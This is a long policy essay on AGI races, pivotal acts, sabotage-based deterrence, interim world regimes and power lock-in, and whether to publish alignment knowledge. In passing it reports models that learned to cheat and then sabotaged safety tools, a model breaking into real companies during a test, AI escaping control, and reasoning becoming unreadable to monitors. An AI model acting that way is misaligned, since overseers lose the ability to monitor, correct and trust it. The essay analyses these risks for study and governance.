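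They see three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each. First, its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the state would not need to hurry. Second, the state might keep its project secret, but it could hardly hide the electricity, chips and researchers involved. Third, its rivals might expect to win, but they would believe this only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

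Late 2026 looks most like the third case. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American ones on public benchmarks, so the Chinese government has little reason to think it has already lost. An intelligence explosion could change that within weeks. The leader's growing superiority would then give rivals a much stronger reason to attack while they still could.

Theft creates a similar problem for the leader. Its advantage may disappear if foreign spies can copy its research, but preventing theft leaves foreign governments with one fewer alternative to an attack.

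Even an aligned AGI could provoke this response, because it would be aligned with somebody's goals. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 forum post, imagines a developer with a finger on the button that deploys such an AGI. Every person in the world walks past in turn, hears what the button will do, and gets a gun they can use to stop it. The post guesses that the developer would be dead before the hundredth person walked past. A commenter replied that people could have said much the same about industrialisation, and that someone else could sell an AGI that did whatever its customers wanted. This reply is more convincing for an AGI sold as a product than for one whose developer intends to stop all rival projects.

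### Whether the fear would be justified

James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that AGI would end nuclear deterrence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of an opponent's weapons at once, in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its command systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a bomb. In his view, even a state with a far stronger economy and better conventional weapons could not safely invade the defender. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, similarly thinks that an AI-assisted attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

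If Fearon is right, a pivotal act against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous for the country that tried it, and foreign states would have less need to strike first. But this would restrain them only if they knew he was right. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for peace than what it can do. A government that wrongly expected an American AI to disarm it could start a war to prevent it.

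Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans build AGI first, copy it through espionage, and then make better use of it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) agrees that China does not yet seem bent on racing, and warns the United States against provoking it.

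Katzke and Futerman think that well-informed states would rather not race. They illustrate this with a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race between them is worth 1 to each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state that held back gets 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint is the better choice when

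10q > 2q + (1 − q)

that is, when q is above one in nine. A state would therefore need only slight confidence in its rival. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, it would need better than even odds, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did.

The last case resembles the game between companies, where racing alone was worth 0.8 and mutual restraint 0. Katzke and Futerman expect states to behave differently because they put their survival first. If a catastrophe counted as −10 instead of −1, the lone racer's 10% risk would lower the value of racing from 0.8 to −0.1, and it would prefer restraint. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether leaders care that much more about survival than about winning, and whether they take the risk seriously.

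It also depends on whether the two sides can check on each other. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make an agreement verifiable. Vaynman and Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, think that the civilian and military uses of AI in general are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into each side's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description fits better for now, because the leading developers are private companies that use the same technology for research and for products they sell to the public.

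A state could also try to reassure its rivals without a treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might make others more confident that it would not trample on them. They might only need to believe that the restraint would last until they had caught up or gained some other advantage. A company secretly planning a pivotal act would make such assurances false, even if the government offering them was sincere.

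### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that states will want to attack rival projects and tries to make this a source of stability. Under its proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), the great powers threaten to sabotage any project that is about to give one of them superintelligence. They would start with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying to build superintelligence alone. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as nuclear deterrence does.

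In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage is feasible because AI companies have weak security, chip supply chains are fragile, and large data centres give off too much heat to be built underground easily. They suggest that states treat fully automated AI research as a red line. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for other states to notice and respond.

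MIRI doubts that states could monitor this line. AI takes over research gradually, so a developer could keep advancing without doing anything that clearly justified an attack. Foreign spies would have to judge how capable the next model would be, which its own developers often cannot predict. States could demand inspections, but they would have to back those demands with threats against projects they did not yet understand well.

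Sabotage might also fail to stop a rival project. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have damaged. David Abecassis, who wrote the MIRI analysis, reports that in the simulation exercises he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both projects but never halted either. If sabotage only causes delay, a state may have to threaten something worse to be taken seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the same danger if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, because missiles would then be the only remaining threat.

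A delay can still matter when the lead is short. Six months of disruption would wipe out a rival's three-month lead, provided the saboteur's own project kept running. The other country could retaliate with sabotage of its own.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its project, since it would lose the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would at least have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. They also think critics blame MAIM for dangers that exist in any race to superintelligence. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether a race between countries only months apart would give either side a decisive advantage.

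Delaney later reviewed the whole debate and broke the prediction into three steps, using China as the state that fears being left behind:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

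Together these give 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 25% chance that deterrence of this kind works. The same figures imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. In some of those cases the Americans would carry on in better-protected data centres, and in others there would be a war. Delaney offers the percentages as personal judgements, but it is hard to see how a policy could keep much of the chance that deterrence works without accepting some risk that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

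American policy analysts are already discussing such attacks. In August 2026, CNAS recommended that American officials run an exercise on how and when they might halt a Chinese AGI project. It also recommended preparing to steal the technology if China built AGI first. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report as suggesting that a state which had fallen behind could sabotage the leader through "physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". Chinese analysts can read these recommendations too, although running an exercise would not mean the US had decided to attack.

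### The American nuclear monopoly

Once before, a country was the only one with a weapon that could have changed the world order, and knew that a hostile rival was trying to build it. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, the United States could have tried to stop the Soviet project by force.

When only the United States had atomic weapons, some people wanted the West to use that advantage against potential rivals. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and if such a country began to make them, it would destroy that country's capacity to do so before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West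 should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, urged the Western powers to press their demands before the Soviet Union had the bomb.

The American government first tried to reach an agreement. Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic production, from uranium mining onwards, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first. A UN commission approved the plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet support it was never adopted.

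This counts against Critch's hope that evidence will move outsiders to regulate. Hiroshima showed the danger of nuclear weapons very clearly, and it persuaded most governments that the world needed controls, but it also persuaded Stalin that he needed a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up an advantage first. A company that offered to submit to control after it had built AGI would face much the same distrust.

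When the plan failed, the United States did not resort to force, partly because its monopoly was weaker than it looked. The country had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe.

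The Americans also thought they had more time. In 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, about four years later than the actual date. Spies inside the American project had helped the Soviet Union build the bomb faster. A developer with a three-month lead could lose its chance to act through a much smaller mistake.

Finally, many Americans found a surprise attack on a recent ally repugnant. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators.

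AGI might remove several of these obstacles. It could help find hidden facilities, and it might disable computers without killing anyone, which would make the moral objection seem weaker. That would make an attack more tempting, but a victim that lost its AI, and perhaps its military networks, might respond as if it had been bombed.

The people who called for preventive war feared that two hostile nuclear powers would eventually destroy each other. So far that has not happened, although the United States and the Soviet Union came close in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fear of retaliation can influence a decision to use atomic bombs. The second step in the pivotal act argument does not fail for the same reason, because a badly aligned AGI could cause a catastrophe that its owners never wanted, and threatening them would not deter the AGI.

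The restraint of the 1940s also depended on people whom a company with AGI might not need. An atomic attack would have required a president to order it, airmen to fly the missions and allies such as Britain to provide bases, and any of them could have objected. A chief executive with an obedient AGI could order the destruction of every rival's chips without needing the help of anyone likely to object.

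## A temporary regime and the risk that it becomes permanent

Once an organisation had used AGI to stop every rival project, it would have to decide how long to stay in charge. People who support a pivotal act usually say it should run only an interim regime and hand over power once the danger has passed.

An interim regime could be a dictatorship, if one chief executive directed the AGI, but a board or an alliance of elected governments could also run it. It would have some of the powers of a world government, because it could overrule any country that tried to build a rival AGI. It might use those powers only to prevent rival AGIs and leave taxes, schools and borders alone. Most plans for a world government are much broader and have no end date.

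In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, having made itself safe from extinction, takes as long as it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Defenders of an interim regime hope that it would make such a period possible. But the regime could also ruin the reflection, since the people in charge could decide which ideas everyone else got to hear.

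### Soares's caretaker

Nate Soares of MIRI has often heard the objection that a small group should not have so much control over everyone's future, and in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022) he partly agrees. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AGI, but he doesn't see one, and he thinks institutions run by committees work badly. He concludes that whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe has to do it, and should then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for people's moral views to improve. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent 2,000 years ago, and argues that no company, government or nation today should do the same with its values.

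Soares thinks developers will most likely fail at alignment and everyone will die. If they succeed, he feels fairly good about the handover, because people could study the options for as long as they liked with no immediate risk of anyone destroying the world. He also trusts the people involved, arguing that solving alignment takes unusual competence and sanity, and that people with those qualities tend to be willing to give the decision away. As far as he knows, every serious alignment researcher is trying to avoid imposing their own views.

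This is evidence about researchers, who may not be the people in charge. OpenAI's founders also began by talking about distributing power, and two years later they were arguing over which of them would have control. Solving alignment is also weaker evidence of good judgement if AI does much of the work, as many developers now hope. A chief executive could then own an aligned superintelligence without having shown any special wisdom.

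Soares guesses in a footnote that it would make little or no difference whether an AI worked out what he would want after ideal reflection or what all of humanity would want. If that were true of everybody, it would hardly matter who held the power. But nobody can test the guess, and it would be convenient for anyone who wanted to keep power.

One reader also objected that a future free to develop in any direction could include torture. A caretaker who forbids torture has already made one moral decision for everyone, and would have to decide which others to make.

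### Forethought's design and the Intelsat precedent

The design Forethought published in January 2026 depends less on anyone's character. A coalition of democratic governments would control the first AGI project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought leaves out the rest of the world partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also worries that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

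Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If each person had one vote instead, a country could use advanced technology to multiply its citizens, for instance by creating digital people, and outvote everyone else. If each country had one vote, people in about a hundred smaller countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Fixed shares would become unfair as populations changed, which is one reason to renegotiate them.

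The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require members to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. By then, they would have had time to think and could ask superintelligence for advice. Forethought calls both notes work in progress.

The model for this temporary regime is Intelsat, which ran the first global communications satellite system. In 1964 the United States was well ahead in the technology and wanted a quick agreement. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the country started with 60.1% of the votes and in return promised to renegotiate later. American negotiators tried to make the interim terms last as long as possible.

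Those terms did not expire automatically. Article IX, in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), set 1 January 1970 as the target for a permanent agreement to take effect, but Article XV kept the interim terms in force until the permanent agreement replaced them. Negotiations began in February 1969 and took more than two years. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, just over three years late.

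The United States did give up power. The new terms capped its vote at 40%, and COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, lost that role after a transition. Washington could have blocked the new agreement, which needed approval from members holding two-thirds of the investment shares, because the United States held more than half.

The United States had reasons to go along. Other countries had to build the ground stations or let Americans build them, and they had a say over radio frequencies. The United States also wanted to win over developing countries in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink. A country with AGI, however, might expect its lead to grow and its need for partners to disappear. Forethought acknowledges that this would make the country less willing to give up influence later, and leaves open whether anyone could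 enforce the bargain once one member had a decisive strategic advantage.

The draft AGI treaty shares Intelsat's weakness because it has a deadline but no rule for what happens if the members miss it. Major decisions, including changes to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States would have 52%, so it could keep the interim terms in place by voting no.

The other members might also have less protection than the two-thirds rule suggests. Outsiders, including companies, could buy 23% of the equity, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it and only the remaining 77% counted, the American share of the vote would be

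52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

or just over two-thirds. In its summary of the proposal, Forethought adds that two-thirds of the founding members must also agree to major decisions, which would stop the United States from acting alone. The draft treaty text leaves this condition out.

The physical safeguards may matter more than the votes. All nine founding governments would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. Each would also hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking the model would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These safeguards could defeat an American attempt to keep control, unless the United States had already copied an unlocked model to a data centre without a kill switch.

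Five years is also a long time if an intelligence explosion compresses a decade of ordinary AI progress into one year, as it did in some of Davidson and Houlden's simulation runs. By the deadline, the interim government might already have made the most important decisions, such as who owns the resources of space.

### Who could make the holder leave

A promise to step down is easiest to believe when breaking it would be dangerous. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at 1, a peaceful retirement at s, and being overthrown at −1. If he overstays, his opponents overthrow him with probability p. Overstaying is then worth

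(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

and he leaves if s is higher than that. If p is one third, he leaves as long as retirement is worth more than a third as much to him as power. If p is zero, he leaves only if he would rather not rule.

Rulers often overstay even when somebody could stop them. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Mila Versteeg and colleagues surveyed presidents worldwide who had reached the end of their permitted terms since 2000. About a third tried to stay on, usually by changing the constitution or getting judges to reinterpret it. About a third of those attempts failed, mostly because of widespread public resistance, and courts were rarely much of an obstacle. It is encouraging that the other two-thirds of presidents did not try, but they all governed countries with voters, soldiers and rival politicians, and some of them must have expected to fail.

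Emergency powers come closer to an interim regime, because a government takes them to deal with a danger and is expected to return them. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A 4% risk in an ordinary year, for example, would rise to 7%. Some of the increase may be because countries declare emergencies when their democracies are already in trouble. Even on the raw figures, most emergencies do not end in dictatorship.

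A time limit helps only if someone independent can refuse to extend it. The Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to lapse after four years. By then Hitler had banned every other party. His parliament renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and he extended it himself in 1943.

The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and for about three centuries, as far as the surviving records show, they gave up the office. Their soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home, and the other magistrates stayed in office. By the first century BC, generals had armies that depended on them personally. Sulla became dictator with no time limit and then resigned, but Julius Caesar had himself made dictator for life. An obedient AI workforce would resemble these later armies.

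At least one ruler with no local equal has given up power. After Japan surrendered in 1945, the United States occupied it, rewrote its constitution and could have stayed as long as it liked. Most of Japan regained its sovereignty in April 1952, though the United States kept Okinawa until 1972 and still has bases in the country. The American government answered to voters who wanted their soldiers home, and it needed an ally against the Soviet Union. A company that ruled the world would not face these pressures to give up power, because it would have no home electorate and no foreign enemy.

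The company might try to make its AI enforce the promise by training it to stop obeying the company after a certain date unless an outside body renewed the company's authority. This would achieve little if the company could retrain the AI. If nobody could retrain it, any mistake in its instructions would become permanent, including a mistake about who should take over. Dividing the power to retrain it among several governments would avoid both problems, but they would have to get their share before the company became strong enough to refuse.

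### Deciding that the danger has passed

An interim regime also needs a clear end point. Soares would end it once the acute risk of extinction was over. That moment would be harder to recognise than the end of a war, when everyone can see the surrender, because people would still know how to build AGI after the last rival project had closed.

Rob Bensinger, who helped edit Soares's essay, argued in the comments that the danger would grow as chips get cheaper and training more efficient. He expects that people will eventually be able to train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer. If he is right, the regime could never simply lift its controls. Its successor would need the same enormous power to monitor the world's computers, so the handover would transfer that power rather than end it.

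Bensinger also thought that there might be only one to five years between AI that matches the best scientists and AI that far surpasses them, too little time to build new international institutions slowly. Another commenter answered that the great powers could agree on controls in less than five years, and extend them to smaller states, companies and individuals as the technology spread. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and states signed a treaty in 1972. The United States and Russia negotiated the New START nuclear treaty in about two years. Bensinger's objection also applies only to the period before an interim regime is in place. Once the regime had stopped the race, there would be time to spend two to five years negotiating a treaty, and the regime would have less excuse for staying on much longer than that.

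Whoever held the AGI would have the best information about the remaining danger and the most to lose from declaring it over. Any honest person who had just prevented a catastrophe would be afraid of handing control to someone careless. There would always be some risk that the next government would make a mistake, so the holder could always find a truthful reason to wait another year.

A regime could reduce this bias by letting a separate body decide whether the regime should continue. For instance, the regime's authority could lapse every year unless that body voted to renew it. Inaction would then end the regime, whereas under Intelsat's rule inaction prolonged the existing arrangement. The separate body would need its own experts and AI, because it could not judge the danger if it had to rely on the regime's.

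### Who would rule inside a company

If the holder were a company, its directors and shareholders would make these decisions. Forethought objects that corporate governance is "not designed to govern political power" and that nobody has tested it for that purpose. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or, after AGI, ignore it. If the board kept control, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society.

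Anthropic has gone further than most companies to prevent investors from controlling its mission. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). Under the arrangement shown in its October filing before the sale, a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The founders keep that vote even though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. It ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

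Another single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in it. They include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the head of a national security think tank. In principle the trust elects most of the board. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains that the trust chooses three of the seven directors and the other shareholders, in practice the founders, choose three. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

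Ortutay reports that the founders are likely to control this committee. Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, will sit on it, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The trust and the founders can therefore each deny the other a reliable majority. This is a real check, and few other companies have anything like it.

The trust has limits, however. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor whom Ortutay interviewed, points out that it cannot make the company's everyday decisions. If the trustees disagree with those decisions, they have to remove directors, and they may not be able to remove a majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit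 Trust* (2023) describes similar terms, under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

According to KSL's report on the filing, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once the founders' special share has gone. About a third of the seats will open each year, so anyone who wanted a new majority would have to win at least two annual elections. This protects the company from a hostile buyer, but it would also slow an attempt to remove a board that was misusing AGI.

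OpenAI had its own structure for putting its mission first, but it failed in its most public test. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal authority, but the company could not function without its staff. After AGI it could, so the winner of a similar dispute might be whoever had the passwords to the AI.

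All of these rules rely on courts to enforce them. A shareholder can sue a director in Delaware, where many American companies are registered, and the police will back up the judgment. A company that could overrule the American government could ignore a Delaware judge. Anthropic's structure might still help before the company became that powerful, if the trust's directors learned of a plan to seize power and warned the authorities.

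### If the regime stays

If the AI is perfectly obedient and the regime never ends, Bostrom's warning about putting all the eggs in one basket would apply to every mistake the ruler made. In 1959 the Chinese defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote privately to Mao Zedong about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him and pressed on, and the famine killed tens of millions of people. An AI adviser might have given Mao better figures, but Mao had already punished someone he knew for telling him the bad news. The policy changed partly because other leaders had enough power to help reverse it. A ruler whose officials were all obedient AIs would have no colleagues able to do that.

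Regimes of this kind usually fall because people stop cooperating. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. AI could weaken every one of the routes by which they fell:

| How the leader fell | Number of leaders | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 205 | AI could replace the officers and officials who plot coups |
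| Popular uprising | 32 | Robot police would not change sides, and surveillance could find the organisers early |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Strikes would matter less to an automated economy |
| Assassination | 20 | AI could screen everyone who came near the ruler |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | No foreign state would be strong enough |

Insiders overthrew about two-thirds of these leaders. Machines that stayed obedient would therefore remove the most common danger to a ruler, even if they did nothing about the others.

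Unless medicine advanced a great deal, the ruler would still die, but a dictator's death seldom brings down the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. A successor can change course, though, as Nikita Khrushchev did after Stalin.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to preserve a set of values almost perfectly and pursue them for millions of years or longer. A regime's values usually change because people forget or reinterpret them, and because people die and their children disagree with them. A regime with AGI could store an exact copy of an AI that understood the founder's wishes and compare later AIs with it. If one began to depart from those wishes, the others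 could correct it. This could be a disaster even if the founder were sincere and decent. Such a ruler in 1800 might have made slavery or the legal subjection of wives permanent.

The post would also appeal most to people who want unlimited power, and they would compete hardest for it, so a careful first holder might have a much worse successor. If each holder has a 90% chance of being decent and passing the job on peacefully, the chance that five in a row will do so is 59% (0.9⁵). A system that could remove bad rulers would recover from one failure, but under this regime one failure might be permanent.

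Experts on AI risk take this kind of danger seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025. The survey was a three-round Delphi study, in which participants see one another's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers. On average, the experts gave the centralisation of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual, and an 11% chance if they took practical, affordable precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

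The 18% covers more than the chance that someone takes over the world. The category includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. Only people with expertise in a given risk rated its severity, and they may be inclined to think it important. The effect of precautions is more informative. They reduced the estimated risk from competition between developers by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, but reduced the risk from centralised power by less than 40%. One participant called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the developers of AI are often the people best placed to profit from it.

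### Whether a human ruler would be better than a rogue AI

The case for an interim regime assumes that people in control, even a few, would be far better than an AI that had escaped control. Tom Davidson questions this in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), a set of rough notes. He observes that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Humans often benefited from selfishness and cruelty as they evolved, and still do in ordinary life. Developers can choose what they reward in an AI, and can watch its behaviour far more closely than anyone can watch a person's. He thinks an AI of roughly human ability might therefore live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

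Ruthless people are more likely to try to seize the world, so a person who succeeded would probably be more ruthless than most. But the same reasoning counts against an AI that took over, because its training would have failed in some important way. The good behaviour of today's models would therefore be a poor guide to its goals. In experiments, models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety tools, which suggests that such a failure can spread to other kinds of behaviour.

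A human ruler would also probably want people to exist. Even a selfish one might have friends, enjoy music and care what others thought of him, whereas an AI could have goals in which human life played no part. But cruelty and revenge are human motives. An indifferent AI might kill everyone, but it would have less reason to keep people alive to punish them. Rule by the worst humans could conceivably be worse than extinction, while rule by an average one would probably be much better.

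Davidson's argument therefore does not show that human takeover is worse on average, and his title says only that it might be. But the argument does undermine the idea that an interim regime is safe once the AI obeys, because if a ruthless person ended up in charge, a perfectly obedient AI would give that person everything they needed.

### The case for a benevolent holder

A good ruler with a decisive advantage could end the race that pushes developers to cut corners, prevent wars between great powers and give everyone time to think. It could do this while controlling little besides advanced chips. It could also be generous while keeping most of the wealth. If AI made the world's output a hundred times larger and the ruler kept 90%, everyone else together would still have ten times what the whole world produces today.

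Some people have also had great power and given it up. George Washington resigned his command in 1783 when he might have used his army to rule. King Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of Franco's powers in 1975 and helped bring in democracy. A chief executive who sincerely believed Soares's argument might do the same, and if the only alternative were extinction, it would be reasonable to take that chance.

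Washington and Juan Carlos had other people to hand power to. Congress already existed in 1783, and Spain had political parties, neighbouring democracies and a public that wanted change. A benevolent holder of AGI could keep such successors available by leaving national governments, courts and a free press intact, and by giving other countries AI good enough to check its claims. It could also share out the kill switches and the power to retrain its AI. A developer that meant to step down would lose little by taking these steps before it had a decisive lead, and other governments would have reason to distrust one that refused.

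## Sharing the knowledge of how to align AI

If the first developer to build AGI feared what other projects might do, it could tell them how to build AGI safely instead of stopping them by force.

The first organisation to build AGI would have to decide how much of its alignment knowledge to share. This knowledge consists of methods, such as training procedures and tools for catching deception, and findings about what the organisation's own models do wrong, for example that one of them broke into real companies during a test. Sharing the model itself is a separate decision, because an organisation can explain how it trains an AI to be honest without letting anybody else use that AI.

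### The argument for publishing

The case for publishing alignment knowledge rests on four claims:

1. A developer that builds AGI second or third can still cause a catastrophe.
2. It is less likely to do so if it knows how to align its AGI.
3. Outsiders find mistakes that a small, secretive team misses.
4. Alignment knowledge gives rivals little help in building more powerful AI.

If all four claims are true, publishing makes every project safer with little loss to the publisher, and it weakens the case for a single guardian. Supporters of a pivotal act already accept the first claim, since it is their reason for wanting to stop other developers. The other three are easier to dispute.

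*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an online forum post, makes the argument to governments, which it expects to take over AGI development from companies. In its example, the United States has found a better way to detect deceptive answers from AI. If the government classifies the method, rival states will continue with less safe AI and may lose control of it, which would endanger Americans too. If the government publishes the method, its rivals' AI becomes safer and the United States keeps its lead in capability. The post considers any lost lead time tiny compared with the reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

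The post proposes that states release their alignment code, training procedures and tests in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. It concedes that security agencies would never do this voluntarily. Democratic institutions would have to force them to, as they have with freedom-of-information laws, before national security exemptions became entrenched. This wouldn't work in a country without an independent legislature. But the proposal doesn't depend on China publishing anything, because Americans would benefit even if Chinese developers only used what American ones had published.

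In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and used to work at OpenAI, guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer, for fear of provoking a public backlash and spurring on their competitors. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was aligned, and company leaders and a few officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. These leaders and officials might, for instance, have to choose whether to retrain a model so that people could monitor its thoughts, which would take time and money and make the model perform worse. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned AGI that this small group believed to be aligned. If the group did align it, they could use it to take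 over.

He previously thought that openness would intensify the race, and that the best way to keep bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects competitors to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. For example, they might fear prosecution for risks they had taken earlier and ask their AI how to avoid it. He also doubts that secrecy would work against foreign governments. Soviet spies found out about the work of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, even though the project hid it from Congress.

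Kokotajlo wants companies to report how well their best internal models perform, publish their reasons for thinking those models safe, and let employees criticise those reasons in public without asking permission. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. The same few people would still make the decisions, but the rest of society would know what was happening. He does not want companies to publish their models' parameters, because terrorists could then use the models.

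### Whether other developers would be safer

A published alignment method helps only developers whose AI works like the AI it was designed for. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and developers catch some misbehaviour by reading it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (October 2026) that the leading models are becoming harder to monitor in this way. Tomek Korbak had been investigating why this had happened in OpenAI's Astra-class models. If a competitor's AI reasoned in strings of numbers that nobody could interpret, the best published tool for reading a model's reasoning would be useless to that competitor.

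Even a method that works on every model may take a lot of time or money. A competitor that reads about Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments may decide that it can't spare the time, especially in the kind of close race that worried Bostrom. Methods that take little time or money may spread once somebody publishes them, but developers probably need an agreement before they will all adopt the more demanding ones. Mikita Balesni was working on such an agreement at OpenAI, under which several companies would commit to keeping their models easy to monitor.

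Knowing how to align AI might also make a developer bolder. Suppose, as an illustration, that a rival's AGI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if the rival builds it now, and that a published method would cut this to 10%. A rival that was going to build it anyway becomes 20 percentage points safer. But a rival that would have waited at 30% and goes ahead at 10% adds 10 points of risk that did not exist before. If p is the chance that the rival would have gone ahead anyway, publishing lowers the risk when

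0.3p > 0.1

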